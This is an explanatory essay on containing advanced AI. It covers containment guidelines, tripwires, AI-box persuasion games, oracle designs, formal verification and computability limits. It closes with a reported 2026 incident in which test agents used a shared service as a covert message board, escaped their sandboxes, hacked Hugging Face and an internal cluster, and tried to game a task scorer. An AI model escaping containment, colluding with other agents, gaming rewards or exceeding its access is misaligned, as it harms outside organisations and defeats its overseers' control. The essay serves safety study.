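Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote for research teams that need to test a system before using it. Their first paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Their 2017 guidelines describe containment as a temporary tool for a team to use while working on more durable kinds of safety, such as teaching the system human values or getting it to accept correction. Babcock and colleagues think developers are very unlikely to get these methods right on the first try.

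An enclosure for testing an AI system has to protect the tests as well as the outside world. Physically disconnecting the system from the internet (an air gap) does not stop the system from falsifying results, interfering with monitors or making lasting changes to its hardware. Software barriers also have weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found critical ones from the previous two years in every major isolation product they looked at.

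They therefore recommend defence in depth, which combines several barriers with alarms that give developers a chance to shut the system down if it breaks through one. If three barriers each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% when the failures are independent, but 10% when the same flaw opens all three. This is a good reason to follow their advice to mix types of barrier, such as physical isolation, operating-system restrictions and virtual machines.

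Large AI systems are harder to enclose because they run on many connected machines, which most isolation tools cannot handle without considerable adaptation. They also use graphics chips, whose complicated control software needs low-level access to the hardware. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues were not yet sure how to deal with the risk this poses.

Security also conflicts with usability. Researchers who find a container too restrictive may disable an essential part of it to get their work done. The guidelines propose three levels:

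- Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. It suits teams that do not expect to build an AGI but want protection in case they do so without noticing.
- Medium containment adds modest costs, for instance from specialised hardware or from outside supervisors who practise with drills. It suits teams that know their system may have reached human level.
- Heavy containment assumes that a superintelligence could exploit any weakness that seems possible in theory. The team might allow only a few yes-or-no answers, or put the data centre somewhere very inaccessible.

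Babcock and colleagues expect competing developers to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. A company in a race could therefore still be using medium containment when its system needs heavy containment. Slowing the race could make stronger enclosures practical, so the two safeguards partly complement each other.

Observing the system also conflicts with containing it, because anything that people read, including an alarm message, is a channel from the system to them. The guidelines warn that alarms may therefore have to omit details of what happened, which would leave investigators with less information.

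A technical tripwire detects events such as the system modifying itself, while a semantic tripwire checks its plans for dangerous content, such as an intention to deceive its developers. Developers would learn more from a semantic tripwire, but they would need to know in detail how the system works to design one. The system should not be able to read either kind, because it could then look for ways around it. Developers might also ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

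Keeping the system ignorant can interfere with making it safe. Researchers can limit it to a narrow virtual environment with few clues about the outside, as DeepMind arguably did with an AI that played Atari games. But a system meant to learn human values needs information about people's preferences, which would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues expect that other safeguards will have to compensate for the added risk.

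The staff are another weakness. Only a few people need direct contact with the system, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But an employee might still release the system for ideological reasons, and a working prototype would attract spies.

### What each design assumes about the system inside

The designs are difficult to rank because their authors had different systems in mind.

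| Design | Assumption about the system inside | When its authors expect it to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated world (Chalmers) | It knows almost nothing about people | Almost certainly at superintelligence; early AI and AI+ should allow a period of observation |
| Confinement protocol (Yampolskiy) | It may be superintelligent and may use covert channels | No fixed level; the protocol delays harm and is unlikely to hold for long |
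| Oracle (*Thinking inside the box*) | It may be unfriendly and much more intelligent than its programmers | Boxing alone is unsafe at superintelligence, because of persuasion |
| Light containment (Babcock and colleagues) | It is probably below human level | Probably by superintelligence, with some risk of escape before then |
| Medium containment (Babcock and colleagues) | It may have reached human level | No exact level, but superintelligence calls for heavy containment |
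| Heavy containment (Babcock and colleagues) | It is superintelligent and can exploit any theoretical weakness | No fixed level; they reject all containment as a long-term solution |

Babcock and colleagues point out that anyone can invent a security system they cannot break themselves, so a sound design needs time and review by many independent experts. A fast intelligence explosion would leave little time for that, because a container designed for a human-level system might have to hold a much more capable successor within months.

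## Deciding what may leave the enclosure

Chalmers objects that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because nobody could observe the system inside. The operators of any enclosure therefore face a dilemma, since observing the system already lets it affect the world.

This rules out only perfect containment. A sealed computer can produce a weather forecast that leads people to take umbrellas, and it remains sealed. To conclude that the system will escape, one must also assume that some message it could send would lead people to release it, and that it would find and send that message. Chalmers accepts this assumption for a superintelligence but is more hopeful about containing weaker systems.

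*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a simple model in which an oracle chooses one output from a list. At least one output leads to the oracle's release, and release earns the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle will choose an output that leads to release. To prevent release, people have to resist such an output, take it off the list, or arrange for release to earn nothing.

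### Whether a gatekeeper can keep saying no

A gatekeeper is the person or group with the power to let a contained system out. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether talk alone could change a gatekeeper's mind. He played the AI in private text chats against people who could not imagine anything an AI might say to make them release it. He offered to pay the first opponent $10 and the second $20 if they kept the AI contained.

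Yudkowsky described the first two games in *AI-Box Experiments*, posted in July 2002, and then drew up suggested rules. A later player's account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarises the rules. The conversation lasts two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The AI player may not use real bribes or threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to release the AI. Gatekeepers may resist however they like, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

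Yudkowsky won both games. After people began offering him thousands of dollars to play, he played three more, won one, lost two and stopped. In 2013 a player called Tuxedage, who had lost an earlier game, reported a win as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*. Tuxedage called such wins rare exceptions among the many games played, and thought that gatekeepers should win by default.

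Three wins in five games is very little data. Even if the five players had been a random sample, rather than people who chose to take part, the 95% confidence interval for Yudkowsky's success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether he found a general weakness in human judgement or an argument that works only on people who already take AI risk seriously. A gatekeeper who releases a pretend AI also loses at most the bet, whereas a real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse. But a superintelligence should be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

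Yudkowsky himself calls the results anecdotal. They still refute the claim he set out to test, that someone who has firmly decided to say no cannot be talked out of it.

Tuxedage's opponent, who used the name SoundLogic, no longer endorsed the release after thinking it over. With a real system, that change of mind would come too late, so laboratories have good reason to wait between deciding to release a system and releasing it. They could also require several people to agree. In the games, one person had sole authority, and Yudkowsky suggested committees only as a variation for future tests.

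### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on thousands of people, though not on gatekeepers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people over 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses for success.

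The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Change in agreement (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 second | about 14 |

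The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's advantage but did not eliminate it. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages did eliminate it, apparently because the AI could no longer include as many facts. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accuracy mattered much less than the number of facts, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

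In a further experiment, participants were asked to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of the effect on opinions faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this offers little protection when an AI has to persuade a gatekeeper only once.

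In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found a much smaller effect when the AI could argue only if the subject came up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever it came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

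The small effect is reassuring for elections, because a chatbot cannot make voters sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters whom one campaign targeted with chatbot messages in the American midterm elections replied. But a gatekeeper's job is to pay attention to the AI, and its release is bound to come up. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison. It is still not very close, because someone with a mild opinion on economic policy has less reason to resist persuasion than someone whose job is to keep a dangerous system contained.

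These experiments suggest that gatekeepers should read short, delayed reports instead of chatting with the AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than single messages from the same models.

Gatekeepers should also hear the opposing case before deciding. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Arguments against the theories were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for them, but later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Experience with an AI also helps if people learn of its mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz followed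 an AI's advice less often after its unreliability became clear.

### Narrowing the channel

Operators who do not trust themselves to resist persuasion can limit how much the system can tell them. This limit can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A thousand words of English contain about 6,000 characters. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the total is very roughly 6,000 bits.

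| Output | Bits | Number of possible messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 | 3 |
| A probability to three significant figures | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 words of English | about 6,000 | about 10^1,800 |

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends restricting a system's answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", because an attempt at persuasion would then take much longer. A system limited to yes or no would have to answer 6,000 questions to convey as much as a two-page memo. But the number of bits in a message doesn't measure how much harm it can do. A false one-bit answer, such as "yes" to "Is this vaccine safe?", could kill many people.

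Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is a more careful version of this idea. The operators estimate the length of the shortest message that could lead to the oracle's release and allow only shorter messages, or they restrict it to a list of answers they consider safe. They reward the oracle according to how well its answer turns out. For example, if they ask which company's shares will do best next week, the reward depends on how the company it chose ranks at the end of that week.

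The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that are harmless individually. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle could send only 32 different messages, but together they could produce any of 1,024 combinations, which may not all be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting a question this way only if the operators can judge and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

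The main weakness of a low-bandwidth oracle is that nobody knows how long a dangerous message has to be. It can also make its own predictions come true. If it names a company and investors buy the shares, the price may rise only because of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

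A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for influencing people. Usually, the operators switch it off with a reward of zero before they read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how well its answer matched what happened. The oracle has no advance information about whether there will be an erasure, so it does best by always answering as if there will be one.

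The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². The oracle maximizes its expected reward by giving its best estimate of what F would be if nobody read o. It earns nothing by tricking people into releasing it, because its reward is 0 whenever people see the answer.

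Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for accuracy after publication, would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. A counterfactual oracle would predict 6.

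The counterfactual oracle's answer is safer, but it predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Once people see the prediction of 6, the actual profit becomes 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw the answers.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of causes and rewards to confirm that the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world. The argument assumes that the oracle cares only about the specified reward, which developers cannot reliably verify for a trained model, and that the automatic scoring system cannot be manipulated.

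The design also restricts what people can ask, because the automatic system has to score the answer without anyone reading it. For the question "Will this treatment work?", doctors would have to test the treatment even when the answer was erased. The oracle also learns only from erased answers, so if 1% are erased, it gets no feedback on the other 99%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so the operators lose no real answers.

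### Checking answers without trusting the system

Operators could worry less about the system's motives if they could check its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could eventually answer on their own, then thoroughly checking about a thousand of the answers. The operators must choose which answers to check at random, after the system has given them, so that it cannot behave well only on the questions they will check.

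If 1% of the answers were false, a thousand random checks would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing them all. But a system that lied once in a million answers would go undetected 99.9% of the time, and one well-timed lie could do serious harm. The method also excludes questions that people cannot answer themselves, which are the ones for which they most need a superintelligence.

The same paper suggests putting one question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie then succeeds only if they all tell the same one. This is less convincing when the oracles share a developer and training data, because they might independently settle on the same lie.

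Mathematics offers a much stronger check. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in roughly 88 hours. According to its article *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published material includes a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

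Lean has a small core program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous steps and the axioms, the statements it accepts without proof. The result does not depend on the author's honesty or ability, or on whether the author is trying to escape. By comparison, Anthropic notes that Andrew Wiles's 129-page 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify.

Operators could state the theorem themselves, run the proof checker inside the enclosure and let out only the verdict, without reading the proof. 10,000 agents could then work for 88 hours and only a single bit would leave the enclosure. The checker would still have to be secure, because a hostile system could write a file designed to exploit a flaw in it.

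People must also check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. This is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader has to check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Two "machine-verified" answers to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check, show why this step is needed. Reservoir's *p_ne_np*, an entry in an index of Lean packages, offers a proof that the answer is no and lists two axioms. Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, offers a proof that the answer is yes. They cannot both be right, so in at least one case Lean has checked something less than what the title claims.

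Most useful outputs have no such checker because nobody can state exactly what they have to satisfy. A program can check the calculations in an aircraft design, but only against the designers' assumptions about weather, materials and pilots. Medical advice has to be tested in clinical trials, which take years and can miss slow or rare effects. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle might offer brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". Programmers can prove that some programs meet a formal specification, but to check the code of a more capable AI they would need a specification of "safe", which nobody has written.

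### When the output is another AI

That gap matters most in an intelligence explosion, where each AI system's most important product is its successor. The operators have to decide whether to let the successor out, or even whether to let it work on the next generation.

Limiting how much information leaves the enclosure doesn't help if operators want the successor model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, contains 16 trillion bits, about as many as 2.7 billion memos of 1,000 words. A counterfactual oracle would need an automatic way to score the successor without letting it affect anyone, and the score would be little guide to how the successor would behave once it could affect people. Random checks work on a long series of answers, each of which can do limited harm. Operators can test a successor on many tasks, but releasing it is a single decision, and it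 may then face situations that none of the tests covered.

Operators could instead let out only a description of how to build the successor. An improved training method might fit in a few pages, which engineers could study and implement themselves. This would make it harder for the old system to hide instructions in the new one's parameters, although the method itself could include a deliberately harmful step. The resulting model would be just as capable as a successor built inside the enclosure, and the engineers would still have to find out what its aims were.

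Chalmers describes an ideal solution, which he associates with Yudkowsky, in which we prove that an AI will always have certain benign values and that every system it creates will have them too. People could then check a successor's proof as they would check a theorem's. Chalmers thinks it is optimistic to expect such a proof for the first AI+. To produce one, today's developers would first have to define benign values precisely enough for a computer, then connect that definition to the billions of numbers that determine what a trained model does.

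Without a proof, the operators have to test the successor inside the enclosure. They then face Chalmers's dilemma again, with a more capable system but the same human gatekeepers. They could ask the previous model to help assess the successor, but the two might collude, like the pair of oracles that each supply half an answer. If the operators respond by further restricting the output of each generation, they will learn less about each new system as the consequences of misjudging it grow.

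## What computability theory says about containment

People who test a contained AI system can miss things, so they would be much safer with a program that could read the system's code and correctly predict whether it will ever do harm. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no program can do this for every system. The Max Planck Society publicized the result in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem is correct but much narrower than either title suggests.

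### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten halts, while one that keeps adding 1 runs forever. The halting problem is to write a program that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might still halt later. Even a tiny program can run for an extremely long time before halting. A machine with six internal states, found in 2010, takes more than 10^36,534 steps to halt.

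Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in the 1930s that the halting problem has no solution. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the usual proof, which starts by supposing that a perfect halting checker, H, exists.

1. Use H to build a new program, G, whose input is the text of any program P.
2. G runs H to find out whether P would halt if its input were its own text.
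3. If H's answer is "it halts", G enters an endless loop. If the answer is "it runs forever", G halts.
4. Now give G its own text. If H's answer is that G halts, G runs forever, and if the answer is that G runs forever, G halts.

H is wrong about G in both cases, so a perfect H cannot exist.

Ordinary programs can be just as hard to predict as the contrived G. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, holds that there is no such number. Working out whether the program ever finds one would therefore settle the conjecture.

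### From halting to harm

Now suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and input and determines whether running them would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues build a program called HaltHarm, which takes any computation T and its input I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, so that this step cannot hurt anyone.
2. If T finishes, it does something that harms people.

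HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts. A perfect harm checker applied to HaltHarm would therefore determine whether T halts, for any program T. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that one of the operations available to it harms people. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed bunker fails this definition because it blocks harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out perfectly sorting harmful actions from harmless ones, but not limiting a system to approved channels, which is what most designers of enclosures mean by containment.

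Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. "Behaviour" here means which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The theorem does not cover facts about the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

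Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this, finding that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. These traits do differ from "behaviour" in Rice's sense, since two programs can give identical outputs while only one of them sends messages through the cooling fan. But this objection does not affect the HaltHarm argument, which does not need Rice's theorem.

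Pérez-Acle adds that anyone who watches a program for long enough will see a forbidden operation if the program ever performs one, but no amount of watching can confirm that it never will. Secrecy is even harder to verify, because sometimes neither a leak nor its absence can be confirmed. For example, a program might be required to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If one version of the report is shorter so far, the program may be leaking the secret, or it may just be producing that version more slowly.

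### Checkers that refuse when in doubt

The main published criticism is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to understand particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

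A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting any program it cannot verify. The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system, admits only extension programs it can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checkers are possible, and conclude that people would have to accept a small but nonzero error rate. A cautious checker can limit those errors to rejecting harmless programs, so that it never admits a harmful one.

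Pérez-Acle proves that every such checker fails to approve infinitely many safe programs. One of them is a program that looks for the checker's approval of itself and does harm only if it finds that approval. A reliable checker can never approve this program, so the program never does harm.

Programs like this seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, but much less so for a contained AI, which might write programs specifically to get past the checker.

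In practice, a cautious checker might reject every useful program. Programmers can rewrite a short extension until the verifier accepts it, but nobody knows how to do that with a frontier model. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted.

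Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, are more hopeful. They agree that no method can check every possible AI, and propose building systems from parts already proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve the proof. There are infinitely many such systems, but nobody has shown that any of them would be as capable as a frontier model.

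CSER also suggests designing an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. People could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to work on for reasons, and an AI could do the same. Developers have mostly not taken this approach. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that today's agents combine a language model with a general-purpose computer on which they write and run code. An agent that runs one program and then, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one does the same thing as HaltHarm. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools does not help if the list includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, because the agent can then give it the dangerous program as data. Franco and Gershenson rule out only complete verification, and still think that people may be able to build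 safe agents.

### Finite computers

The proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no new input, then within 2^m steps it either halts or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself from there. In principle, anyone can therefore check it completely by running it for that long.

In practice this takes far too long. One megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 steps. Melo and colleagues recommend forcing systems to stop within a limit more like 2^80 steps, but even that many would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

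A checker that tries to predict a program's result without running it can fail, because the program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction, as G does. Pérez-Acle uses this trick to prove that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the program's whole time limit. It must also have at least roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. This is a problem in an intelligence explosion, where people would use existing computers to check ever larger successors.

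Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with limited memory. If an agent can remember only the last ten digits it has seen, a checker that only observes its responses may need to examine just over ten billion situations, and each extra digit multiplies that number by ten. Even if the checker can read the agent's code, the task is "PSPACE-complete" in the worst case, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists know of no fast method for such problems, and most doubt that one exists.

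These results also concern the worst case. They show that no checker is fast and correct for every system, but a particular system may have a structure that makes it easy to check.

### Blocking harm without predicting it

A barrier can contain a program without predicting what the program will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever program it runs. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can perform a harmful operation, and physical and informational barriers are meant to remove such operations. Software can do something similar by running a program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle shows that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right is not much faster than running the program in a sandbox.

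Melo and colleagues propose filtering the system's outputs. A separate program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This doesn't require predicting the AI's behaviour, only that the AI produce its output within a time limit. But someone has to write a checking program that can recognise harm.

There is no agreed formal definition of harm. The theorem treats harm as a single labelled operation, so it shows that a perfect checker would be impossible even with a perfect definition. But anyone building a cautious checker or a filter has to supply the definition. Franco and Gershenson think that danger is partly subjective. Alice may consider a program safe if it hurts only Bob, and both may approve one that hurts Eve in a way neither of them can see. A proof that a system meets a bad definition of "harmless" would give its operators false confidence.

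Agents that are safe alone can also be dangerous together, like the oracles that each supply half an answer. In one of Franco and Gershenson's examples, one agent sends a number and stops, and another does something dangerous only if it receives that number. Testing either agent alone would reveal no danger. Similarly, a filter that monitors one agent at a time can miss a dangerous computation split among several.

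### Systems that change themselves

An intelligence explosion adds the question of whether a system proved safe today will still be safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no general algorithm can answer this question. He accepts that people can verify a fixed system at one moment, but argues that this verification cannot be extended automatically to later versions of the system. Using a second general AI to check the first doesn't help, because somebody then has to verify the second.

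He concludes that a system's safety can be certified to last only if its behaviour has stopped changing, which means it is no longer general. This goes further than his proof, which applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe and so rules out only a method that works for every self-modifying system. If a filter that the AI cannot alter lets through only "yes" or "no", the output will always be one of those two words, however much the AI rewrites itself, though a false answer could still do harm.

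### Yampolskiy's claim that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader claim, that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method, including giving it good aims. He accepts that they can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. For more advanced systems he distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

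- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control is the closest to a proof. If someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!", whatever it does both obeys and violates the order. This shows that no system can follow every possible order. But a human employee couldn't follow that order either, and nobody concludes from this that employees are uncontrollable. An AI that followed every consistent order and reported the paradoxical ones would satisfy most people who worry about control.

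His case against delegated control is philosophical. He argues that a superintelligence with better values than ours would have to impose them on us or replace us with people who shared them. This argument depends on what counts as better values and how much people can change while remaining themselves, and neither question has a mathematical answer. He then treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. The failure of both extremes does not prove this, because an intermediate form of control could still provide both safety and control.

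Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. He is applying the theorem by analogy, since it concerns the best possible regulator, whereas a gatekeeper may only need to keep a system within certain limits. He acknowledges that he is "forced to cherry-pick quotes" from this literature.

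He is right that nobody has proved that control is possible, and that a small risk of failure may still be too much when failure could mean human extinction. An intelligence explosion makes this worse because the risk recurs with each new generation of systems. If each generation has a 1% chance of being dangerous and passing its checks anyway, the chance that this happens at least once in 49 generations is about 39%.

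## What happened when AI agents left their test environments

In 2026 several AI companies found that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. This happened because people left connections open by mistake, software had flaws, staff did not act on warnings, and models kept working on a task after it had taken them outside the test. The theorems about perfect checkers had no bearing on these failures.

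### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI was using to measure its models' hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the harmful activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part.

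OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes shared some internal services, and the agents used one as a message board, which Lampson would have called a storage channel. Agents then exploited previously unknown software flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

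METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and 700 joined the attack. They sent about 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
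| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage, takes the affected service offline and blocks the flaws it knows about |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
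| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents therefore had internet access for 11 days before OpenAI began to stop them, almost ten weeks after the first message. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's internal network, not Hugging Face. In that attack, the agents gained full control of a research cluster.

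According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack because it could not rely on an American one.

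### Why the agents did it

Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Greenblatt reports that within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any task. They spent the following days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their answers as legitimately found. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to pass.

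Like the oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the agents got out in pursuit of reward. In their reasoning, they treated internet access as useful for getting a good score, and there is no sign that they valued freedom for its own sake. Giving a system a modest goal does not remove its reasons to get out.

Some agents refused to join, and a few objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others were easily led. One recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but continued after another agent posted a "GO" message. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes comparing answers from several oracles that cannot communicate. The incident casts doubt on that proposal because these agents communicated even though OpenAI had not meant them to.

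### Missing safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI had deliberately left out some safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that restrain OpenAI's public products. In a later experiment, the company's usual instructions and software made models over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym.

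OpenAI also didn't monitor the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, during these tests, although it did so for many of its training runs. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company made it after studying the attack.

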